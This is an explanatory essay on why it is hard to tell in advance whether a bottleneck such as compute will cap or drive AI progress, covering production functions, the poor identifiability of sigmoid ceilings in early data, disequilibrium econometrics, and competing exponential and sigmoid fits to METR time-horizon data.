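# Why it is hard to tell in advance whether a bottleneck will cap AI progress or drive it

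## What does it mean for something to limit progress?

A bottleneck is the part of a process whose capacity sets the pace of the whole. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, the usual candidates are computing power ("compute"), training data, electricity, capital and the judgement of human researchers. A forecaster who expects a compute shortage to hold research back for decades will predict slow progress. Another, who expects companies to buy enough chips to end the shortage, may see it as a sign that progress will jump once the chips arrive.

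The word "limit" is too vague to settle such a disagreement. Economists use a narrower term, *binding constraint*, for an input whose shortage holds output down now, so that more of it would raise output. An input is *slack* when there is more of it than the process uses, so adding more changes nothing for now.

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) uses this distinction to advise developing countries. In its model, each obstacle to growth has a multiplier, the direct gain in welfare from easing that obstacle a little, which is zero if the obstacle does not bind. The paper recommends that governments look for the obstacles with the largest multipliers, which may not be the ones that look largest. For instance, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if it has enough savings but little demand for investment.

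Forecasters need to know how long a constraint will bind, as well as whether it binds now. A *permanent limit* is a constraint that no feasible substitute, redesign or investment will relieve within the period of the forecast, and a *removable limit* is one that can be relieved within that period. Because both terms depend on the period, a shortage of power stations can be permanent for a forecast of next year and removable for one that runs to 2040.

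An input that people suspect of limiting progress may not yet be binding, may be binding but removable, or may be binding for good. A *growth driver* is an input or capability whose increase accounts for growth over a given period. The same input can be a binding constraint one year and a growth driver the next.

### A laboratory with 100 experiments a week

Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a week, and each new idea takes one experiment to test. Its output, the number of ideas it tests in a week, is then the number of ideas its staff propose or the number of experiments it can run, whichever is smaller.

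| Stage | Ideas proposed | Experiments affordable | Ideas tested | Gain from one more experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 160 | 200 | 160 | 0 |

Through the first three stages, output rises exactly with the number of ideas, and compute seems irrelevant. An analyst who concluded that ideas drive growth in this laboratory would be right about those stages. At the fourth stage, the staff propose 160 ideas a week, but compute limits output to 100, so 60 go untested. The laboratory then doubles its compute, and output rises to 160. The staff propose no more ideas than before, so this increase comes entirely from compute, which had been the limit.

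It also has room for 40 more experiments a week again, so ideas are now the binding constraint. If the staff doubled their ideas once more, to 320, output would rise only to 200.

Suppose instead that the laboratory cannot get more chips at any price within the forecast period. Then the fourth row is the last one, and the limit is permanent. The first four rows are the same in both cases, and nothing in the first three shows that compute matters.

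Output in this example is a weekly rate. A laboratory stuck at 100 tests a week still completes 5,200 a year, and its knowledge keeps growing. A cap on research effort is therefore different from a limit on what the research can eventually achieve, though people who talk about AI "hitting a wall" often confuse the two.

### How easily one input replaces another

The rule "take the smaller number" is a simple *production function*, a formula that gives the output for any quantities of the inputs. It describes perfect *complements*, such as car bodies and engines, where more of one is useless without more of the other. The opposite extreme is *substitutes*, inputs that can replace each other, such as equivalent chips from two brands.

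In research, more thought can make up for some of a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give reasons to think it could make up for a lot or only a little. Researchers can save compute by designing experiments better, dropping unpromising ones and trying things out at small scale first. But ideas eventually need to be tested, and the decisive tests may need a lot of compute however clever the researchers are.

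To cover the whole range with one formula, they use a standard tool of economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research effort, K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of people and AI systems, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The exponent ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and is easier to interpret as the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The laboratory can replace labour with compute easily if σ is high, but hardly at all if σ is near zero.

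Now hold compute fixed and let labour grow without end, as it might if AI systems could do researchers' work and their number kept multiplying. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. L^ρ is then 1 divided by a growing number, so it shrinks towards zero and the labour term drops out of the formula. What remains is

(aK^ρ)^(1/ρ) = a^(1/ρ)K

As L grows, output approaches this value but never exceeds it. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so L^ρ and output both grow without bound. When σ = 1, the formula becomes K^a L^(1−a), the Cobb-Douglas case, and output again has no cap.

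With K = 100 and a = ½, the formula gives these outputs:

| Labour L | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 133 | 141 | 146 |
| 400 | 160 | 200 | 225 |
| 1,600 | 188 | 400 | 625 |
| 6,400 | 197 | 800 | 2,025 |
| without end | 200 | no cap | no cap |

After one doubling of labour the columns are still close together. After six doublings the right-hand column stands at ten times the left-hand one.

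The laboratory with its 100 experiments is the extreme version of the left-hand column. As σ falls towards zero, a^(1/ρ) approaches 1, and the cap falls from 200 to K, which is 100. At σ = 0.5, compute becomes limiting gradually as labour grows, with no particular point at which it begins to bind. A 1 per cent increase in compute adds about 0.17 per cent to output when labour is 20, 0.5 per cent when labour is 100 and 0.98 per cent when labour is 6,400. Outside the extreme case, then, "slack" means that more of an input would add very little, and "binding" is a matter of degree.

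Complementarity sometimes follows from simple arithmetic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training method made of two necessary processes, whose compute requirements add up. AI reduces the compute needed for one process but not the other. If each took half the compute at the start, even reducing the first process's compute to zero would only halve the total, so the gain can't exceed a factor of two until someone improves the second process as well. This is the case shown in the left-hand column, where the same formula has σ = 0.5.

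The cap, a^(1/ρ)K, is proportional to K, so doubling the compute doubles the cap. A limit of this sort can be removed by buying more of the scarce input or by changing the process so that it depends less on that input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the second route for human labour. It treats research as many tasks that are complements, with σ between 0 and 1, and some of them only people can do. In this model, better technology raises the research that AI systems deliver per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, so a shortage of researchers could ease without anyone hiring more.

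### The loop in AI research

A company that develops AI models needs compute for several purposes, and it can be short of compute for one but not another. Its researchers, with growing help from AI systems, propose changes to a model's design, training procedure or data. They test these changes by training trial models, and the compute used for this is called *experiment compute*. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

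The proposals that work raise *algorithmic efficiency*, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. As a simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues use the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

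Algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data together determine how capable the next model is. A more capable model then helps with the next round of research, which creates a feedback loop. There is also a slower loop, in which capable models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

Any step in the loop could limit progress. Human labour could run short if AI systems can do only part of the research, for example because they lack the "taste" to choose a good problem. Experiment compute could run short if clever proposals are of little use without large tests. The AI systems that do research also need *inference compute*, the compute for running a finished model, and a shortage would limit how many of them can work at once. A shortage of training compute or good data could hold back the last step, turning better algorithms into a better model.

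Cunningham and colleagues construct an extreme case of that last kind. They suppose that C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 2 to 5 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing. As long as companies keep increasing T ahead of A, every algorithmic improvement has its full effect, and the limit becomes visible only once compute stops growing.

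They do not claim that AI works exactly like this, though they think the evidence is conclusive that algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. They also offer a less discouraging explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because growing compute made those the ones worth finding. If compute stayed scarce for years, researchers might learn to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Redesign might then remove a limit that buying more chips could not.

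How a cap on research effort affects the loop also depends on whether improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu write the speed of algorithmic progress as θA^φF^λ, where A is past progress, F is research effort (Y in the formula above) and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. Economists combine the two exponents into the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/(1−φ).

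Suppose AI systems can fully replace human researchers and the supply of compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and fades when r is below 1. If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, and progress can keep speeding up only if φ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced explosive progress without AI. With φ below 1 and F at its ceiling, algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. The outcome therefore depends heavily on σ, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of it fall on opposite sides of 1.

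Some evidence suggests that the loop already contributes to growth. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it.

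In the terms used here, AI assistance had become a growth driver at Anthropic. METR also saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow progress over the following 12 months, which would make all three "not yet binding" as serious obstacles. METR said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful before the report was published.

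### Two measures of capability

Capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit. Forecasters mostly rely on two measures, and both are needed to follow the arguments about limits.

The *time horizon* expresses an AI model's capability as a length of task. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took a person seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took about nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster took eight hours. Skilled professionals did timed attempts at most of the tasks, and AI models then attempted each task several times.

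For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50 per cent chance of success. This horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and it doubled about every seven months over that period. Horizons at 80 per cent success were four to six times shorter.

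The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work an AI system can do, though people often think it measures how long the system can work by itself. The systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour job. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 system always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

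The figures are also rough. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors cited Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author added that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR began to warn that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out that November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems,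 and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that automatically scored tasks leave out the mess of real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, where the length of research task that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, the time horizon can track progress on tidy tasks well and still be a poor guide to how much research AI can take over.

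The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many tests into one scale. It drew on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

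1 / (1 + e^(−α(C−D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, which has the flatter slope, and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper one.

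No benchmark score can exceed 100 per cent, so progress on any single benchmark must flatten out, even if the underlying capability keeps improving. Epoch AI's index avoids this limit by using models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks to link the two, and it has no maximum. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The index shares the weaknesses of the benchmarks it combines, and a developer can raise a model's score by tuning it to well-known ones.

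When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. Steady growth of 10 points a year would have meant that the time horizon quadrupled every year. The same progress would have been a straight line on the index and an exponential curve in time horizon, so a chart of AI progress can look steady or explosive depending on which measure its author chose.

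## Why does early data say so little about a later limit?

The laboratory with 100 experiments a week showed no sign of its limit until the staff had more than 100 ideas to test. Most real limits set in more gradually. Some of these leave traces in the data long before they matter, but the traces are usually too faint to measure, and other gradual limits leave no early traces.

### Growth curves with the same beginning

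The usual picture of growth that runs into a limit is the *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that grows faster and faster, then slows and levels off. The moment at which it stops accelerating is its *inflection point*, and the level towards which it flattens is its *asymptote*. Sigmoids fit the completed histories of epidemics, animal populations and new technologies very well. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the same curves forecast so poorly. They write growth as

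y' = k · H(y) · y

Here y is the current level, y' is how fast it grows, and k is the growth rate at the start. H(y) is the *damping term*, which is 1 when y is tiny and falls to zero as y approaches the asymptote, L (a level here, not labour). Growth is exponential while H stays close to 1 and slows as H falls.

The best-known sigmoid, the logistic curve, has H(y) = 1 − y/L, so its damping grows in proportion to the level. A real process may slow down in some other way. Sandberg and colleagues consider

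H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

As long as y is below L/2, the expression 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H equals 1 and the equation becomes y' = ky, which doesn't contain L. In this range, y follows the same exponential curve whether the ceiling is a hundred or a billion. Once y passes L/2, H falls in a straight line and reaches zero at L. The inflection point is also at L/2, so growth stays exponential until it begins to slow.

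Suppose that something starts at 1 and at first doubles every year. With three different ceilings, the formula gives these levels:

| Year | L = 100 | L = 1,000 | L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 62 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 96 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 100 | 807 | 1,024 |
| 14 | 100 | 999 | 9,148 |

The three columns are still identical in year 5, but by year 10 the first and third differ by a factor of ten. Even infinitely many error-free readings from the first five years would fit all three ceilings equally well. A quantity is *identifiable* if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. With this damping term, the ceiling L is not identifiable from data below L/2.

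Sandberg and colleagues regard the sharp corner in the formula as a crude approximation to many actual cases, and they also get the effect from a simulated epidemic whose formula has no corner. The simulated population has two groups, one containing a tenth of the people. The groups can differ in how many people are immune and in how long an infected person takes to become infectious. Under two quite different settings, the case counts match for 18 days and then diverge strongly.

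The same can happen with new technologies, whose first buyers are often enthusiasts. If everyone else decides on different grounds, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to estimate how large the market will become.

### When the ceiling leaves a trace

A logistic curve is easier to forecast in principle, because its proportional growth rate falls from the start. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, that rate is already 1 per cent below k, the rate without a limit, and three exact readings are enough to work out the whole curve.

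Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve that starts at 1, has a ceiling of 100, and would double every year without the ceiling. Its readings at the start, after one year and after two years are 1.000, 1.980 and 3.883. The ceiling calculated from these three readings is about 100. If the last reading is 1 per cent too low, the calculated ceiling falls to 49. If it is 1 per cent too high, growth appears not to slow at all, and the calculation gives no ceiling.

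Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of identifiability in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*. A quantity is *structurally* identifiable if an infinite amount of perfect data would determine it, and *practically* identifiable if the available data, with its errors and gaps, determines it well enough. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but early data often leaves it practically unidentifiable or nearly so.

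Sharp and colleagues use the example of a coral reef recovering after damage. A logistic curve fitted to field data levels off with coral covering about 80 per cent of the area. They generated artificial readings from that curve and tried to recover its growth rate and ceiling. With 30 readings from two dates, 2.7 and 6.8 years in, the range of plausible ceilings was extremely wide, even though the curve had already reached about 66 per cent cover by the later date. A curve with slower growth and a higher ceiling passes through nearly the same two points. Replacing some of these readings with ones from nearly 11 years in, when the coral had almost stopped spreading, gave a better estimate. They suspect that the earliest readings, from when coral covered about 8 per cent of the area, may have contained no information about the ceiling.

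In general, early data helps to estimate the growth rate, k, and later data helps to estimate the asymptote, L. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis by Daly and colleagues, who calculated how sensitive a sigmoid growth curve is to each parameter at each stage. Early on, the curve is sensitive to the growth rate and hardly at all to the asymptote. After the inflection point, the reverse is true.

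Sandberg and colleagues also ran a simulation to test whether knowing the growth rate helps in estimating the limit. They used a logistic curve with growth rate k = 1 and limit L = 1, and took five readings before the inflection point, each with a random error (standard deviation 0.05). They then estimated L by Bayesian updating, which starts from a range of candidate values and reweights them by how well each fits the readings. Over 500 repetitions, the mean estimate of L was 0.88 when they treated k as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. Because the second estimate is closer to the true value, they conclude that knowing the underlying process improves the estimate.

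This is weaker evidence than it looks. The procedure assumed at the start that L was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. The average of that range is 1, the true value, so an analyst could have estimated L correctly without using the readings. The estimates also varied more when k was known, with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.14 when it was not. If those figures describe the spread across repetitions, as they seem to, the typical error of a single estimate was a little under 0.2 in both cases. The simulation is better evidence that five noisy readings add little to the analyst's starting assumption. For the first three readings, the true level of the curve was smaller than the typical error.

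### The pull towards the present

Fits to partial data also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic person by person and fitted logistic curves to the case numbers as they came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the fits kept placing it close to the date of the forecast, so the predicted date moved later with each new forecast.

A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its final level, so a fit that places the inflection point at the present implies a ceiling of twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues call this a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about the ceiling, but in their examples the true ceiling was regularly far higher. A forecaster who relies on such fits will keep announcing that the slowdown is starting now, as generations of "peak oil" forecasters did.

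Epidemic forecasters made the same mistake with COVID-19. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper by Wang, Zheng, Li and Zhu that combined a logistic model with machine learning. It predicted that the pandemic would peak in late October 2020 and infect 14.12 million people in total. By September 2021, the number of cases was at least ten times as high.

They advise treating an estimate of L made before the inflection point as a lower bound on the true value if there is reason to believe that damping grows in proportion to the level or faster. If damping instead rises steeply as soon as the level leaves zero, the forecaster should treat the estimate as an upper bound. Early data provides little information about the shape of H, so a forecaster needs some other reason to believe that the limit will take hold late.

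Even after growth slows, it is hard to tell whether the slowdown will last. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* looks back at the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Toronto. It identifies three turning points, which an analyst using its method could have detected 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. Infections began to level off at the first, in late March, but the epidemic escalated again at the second, about a month later. An analyst who had waited for clear evidence of the first slowdown, then used it to project a final total, would have got the total wrong even though the slowdown was real. Similarly, a flattening curve can show that a constraint now binds, but not whether someone will remove it.

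### Small errors and distant ceilings

The elasticity of substitution, σ, raises a similar difficulty, because fixed compute caps output only if σ is below 1. To see how soon output would visibly level off with σ just below that threshold, at 0.9, suppose again that labour grows from a starting level of 1 while compute stays fixed at 1, with equal weights (a = 0.5).

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 |
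|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| without end | 2 | 512 | no cap |

After one doubling of labour, output at σ = 0.9 is less than 1 per cent below output at σ = 1. Research output is hard to define, let alone measure that precisely. Yet σ = 0.9 implies a ceiling at 512 times the starting output, while σ = 1 implies no ceiling.

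The columns start out so close together because a very small increase in labour has the same effect whatever σ is. Here, 1 per cent more labour adds about half a per cent to output. The value of σ determines how quickly that gain shrinks as labour grows relative to compute. Likewise, the ceiling of a logistic curve at first affects only how quickly growth slows. In both cases, early data gives a good estimate of the slope, but the ceiling depends on how quickly the slope falls.

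Even a perfect measurement of that one doubling wouldn't determine the elasticity, because the analyst doesn't know the weights either. Equal weights and σ = 0.9 give an output of 1.405. σ = 1 gives almost the same output if labour's weight is 0.49 instead of 0.5. An analyst needs several observations across a wide range of labour-to-compute ratios to tell a small weight from a low elasticity.

How far σ is below 1 matters more to a forecaster than whether it is below 1. In the σ = 0.9 column, output is capped at 512, but after twenty doublings of labour, roughly a millionfold increase, it would reach only 89, compared with 1,024 if σ were 1. At σ = 0.5, output is within 6 per cent of its cap after four doublings. Both laboratories have a ceiling, but only the one with σ = 0.5 would come close to it within the period of most forecasts.

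### Seeing only the smaller of two quantities

Economists encountered a version of this problem in markets where the price does not balance supply and demand. If buyers want 120 houses and builders offer 100, the records show 100 sales. They also show 100 sales if buyers want 100 houses and builders offer 120. An analyst who sees only the sales can't tell whether supply or demand limited them. The laboratory's records have the same gap, since they list the ideas that were tested but not the ideas that had to wait or any unused capacity to run experiments.

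Jaffee and Fair (1972), in *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, developed four ways of estimating supply and demand from such records and tried them on a model of the housing and mortgage market. One method assumes nothing about how prices behave. It estimates the demand curve, the supply curve and which observations fall on each together, choosing the combination that makes the recorded data most probable.

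This can work when different factors affect demand and capacity. More advertising raises sales at a shop that is short of customers, but not at one already working at capacity. With records of advertising and floor space from enough shops of both kinds, an analyst can work out roughly which shops are which.

Jaffee and Fair's other three methods also use price changes. When buyers want more than sellers offer, the price tends to rise, and the amount sold shows how much sellers were willing to supply. When sellers offer more than buyers want, the price tends to fall, and the amount sold shows demand. Two of the methods use only the direction of the price change. The third also uses its size to measure how large the shortage or surplus is.

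*Maximum Likelihood Methods for Models of Markets in Disequilibrium* (Nelson and Maddala, 1974) sets out four models that rely on prices to different degrees. The simplest doesn't use them. In the most elaborate, the shortage, chance and possibly other factors all affect the price, which is closer to how real prices move.

In AI research, a rising rental price for chips suggests a shortage of compute, while idle chips and rising salaries together suggest a shortage of people. Shortages may be harder to detect inside a company, because managers often allocate compute without charging for it. The length of the queue might then have to substitute for a price. Prices and queues show what is scarce today, but not how long it will stay scarce. A price can rise because nobody will ever be able to make more of something, or because a new factory is two years from opening.

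Sorting the observations by price also creates a bias if an analyst estimates the supply curve only from periods when supply is smaller than demand, because these tend to be periods when supply happened to be unusually low. Kelejian and Fair (1974), in a follow-up also called *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium*, corrected one of the price-direction methods so that its estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows. A study of compute shortages that looked only at laboratories complaining of one would have the same bias.

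An unreliable signal can still be useful. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, showed how to use an indicator that is sometimes wrong about which condition holds, and what errors follow from treating it as always right. They applied the method to the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the 1880s, and found that its members did at times stop cooperating and that prices fell significantly when they did.

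Kiefer (1979), in *On the Value of Sample Separation Information*, used a simple model to analyse mathematically how much it helps to know whether supply or demand is the binding limit. Bode, Koerts and Thurik (1998), in *On the use of disequilibrium models in applied microeconomic research*, could study this more directly because a survey had asked Dutch confectioners which limit they faced. Of 137 shops, 85 could have made more than they sold in 1985, 42 could have sold more than they were able to make, and 10 reported a balance.

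Bode and colleagues then simulated shops like these, so that they knew the true values, and compared estimates made with and without information about which side was binding. The information helped most when the other data was noisy. It reduced the typical error by about 60 per cent on average with noise at the level they had found in the survey data, by about 40 per cent with half as much noise, and by only 8 per cent with a tenth as much.

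Another of their results suggests that a better model may not solve the problem. At the higher noise levels, and without this information, the theoretically correct model did worse than a naive method that estimated supply and demand separately and ignored the difference between the two kinds of shop. Bode and colleagues quote Maddala's remark that analysts who use such models without knowing which side binds are "asking too much from the data".

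The confectioners were an easy case in one respect, because many had already reached capacity and the data included shops on both sides of the limit. A forecaster who studies a limit before it binds has data from only one side, and can conclude only that capacity is at least as large as the highest output so far. In the laboratory's third stage, for example, an analyst who saw 80 tests a week could conclude only that the laboratory had enough compute for at least 80. To learn more, the forecaster would have to change an input on purpose and see how output responds, or find another source of evidence.

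### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general form of the problem, the "new riddle of induction", in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald found to be green before that date is therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds first examined later.

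"Growth is exponential" and "growth is exponential up to L/2" agree about every observation made so far but disagree about the future, as do "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" in Goodman's example. Goodman explained the preference for "green" by arguing that people favour terms that have served them well in past predictions, and "green" has a much longer record.

That answer helps less with growth curves, because forecasters have seen many trends continue and many others level off. Exponential growth is also more likely to stop eventually than to continue forever, since nothing physical can keep doubling indefinitely, whereas "all emeralds are grue" seems absurd. The difficulty is predicting when the growth will stop, which requires knowing something about what produces it.

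### What outside knowledge adds

Knowledge of the mechanism helped with an outbreak of Zika, a mosquito-borne disease, in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the outbreak's final size settled only after the data ran slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes become scarce there from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016, regardless of the case numbers. With an assumed date for the turning point, the estimates settled as more data came in, but they approached the estimate from the full data only as the assumed date approached the real one.

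A mechanism may also show what shape the slowdown will take. If there is reason to think the second half of the curve will mirror the first, a forecaster who sees the inflection point can double the level reached there to get the ceiling. Someone who fits a logistic curve for convenience makes the same assumption without that reason. The fit will give a value for the ceiling, L, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, but that certainty comes from the choice of formula, and Sandberg and colleagues call it spurious.

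Knowing a ceiling from evidence independent of the curve also helps. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are. In the simplest models, a population of P people reaches herd immunity before that, once P(1 − 1/R₀) of them have caught the disease, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. That is half the population if R₀ is 2 and two thirds if it is 3. But early in a new epidemic, R₀ is very uncertain.

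Tátrai and Várallyay, who fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 data, suggested that predictions become reliable once the level passes a third of L. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the fitted estimates of L were often far too low, so a forecaster could easily think the epidemic had passed that point when it had not. They would consider trusting such a rule only if L came from independent evidence. Even then, a forecaster might need to know whether the curve is symmetric.

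The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no maximum, so anyone who fits a sigmoid to either must estimate the curve's ceiling, L, from the data or find a separate argument about what limits AI progress and how much more is possible.

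## Can a fitted curve show where AI progress will level off?

In early 2026, two research groups drew opposite conclusions from nearly the same list of time horizons. METR's researchers had fitted an exponential curve, which has no ceiling. Three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a sigmoid whose inflection point had already passed. METR soon measured newer AI models that neither group had used in its fit, giving a rare chance to compare a fitted ceiling with later results.

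Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of leading models by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The line accounted for at least 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithms, and a straight line through the raw horizons fitted much worse. They had only 12 leading models, so they expected a curve with more parameters to fit the noise and predict badly.

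In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR dismissed the sigmoid too quickly. By their account, METR ruled out an early plateau because the sigmoid it fitted had an inflection point far in the future. Kwa and colleagues claim less in the current version of METR's paper. They write that the beginning of a sigmoid looks very similar to an exponential and that, with no sign of levelling off in the data, a plateau is "essentially impossible to predict".

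Ge and colleagues used 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ · S(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date and S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The ceiling is γ, while δ₁ and δ₂ determine how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Only three of the 15 models came out after that date, so the evidence for a slowdown consisted of three measurements.

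Among models released before June 2025, o3 had the longest horizon METR had measured, at 110 minutes. Since a logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, the fitted ceiling must have been roughly 220 minutes.

### Minutes or logarithms

Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid that minimised the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the curve and the readings. Its error was 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. METR records horizons in minutes, so these figures correspond to typical gaps of about 5 and 18 minutes.

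The comparison favours the sigmoid from the start because it uses a different criterion from METR, which chose its curve to minimise squared gaps between logarithms. The two criteria give very different weights to the same mistake. If one curve puts GPT-2 at 20 seconds instead of 2, and another puts o3 at 121 minutes instead of 110, the first error is larger on a logarithmic scale but much smaller in minutes.

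| Mistake | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 too high by a factor of ten | 0.09 | 5.3 |
| o3 too high by 10 per cent | 121 | 0.009 |

When errors are measured in minutes, the small error for o3 counts over a thousand times as much as the large one for GPT-2. A curve fitted this way can be wrong about the first five years and still have a low total error, as long as it passes close to the last few models. Fitting the logarithms instead gives every doubling equal weight, whether it happened in the range of seconds or hours.

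The uncertainty in measured time horizons is a good reason to prefer logarithms here. In a January 2026 note, METR said this uncertainty is usually a factor of about two in each direction, so a model measured at 110 minutes might really be at 55 or 220. Errors of 5 and 18 minutes are both small by comparison, so the sigmoid's closer fit to the newest models is weak evidence that it is the better curve.

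Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the curves optimise different quantities, and they note that they measured the errors on the same readings they used for fitting. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two. Their results show how much the criterion matters. A more elaborate model they fitted to the individual task results had an error of 203.69, more than seven times that of the simple sigmoid.

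### The next models

When the preprint came out on 9 February 2026, METR had already reported one reading above the ceiling, 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in January. That reading was not enough on its own to refute the sigmoid, because its wide confidence interval included the ceiling.

METR later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, more than three times the implied ceiling. It put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more.

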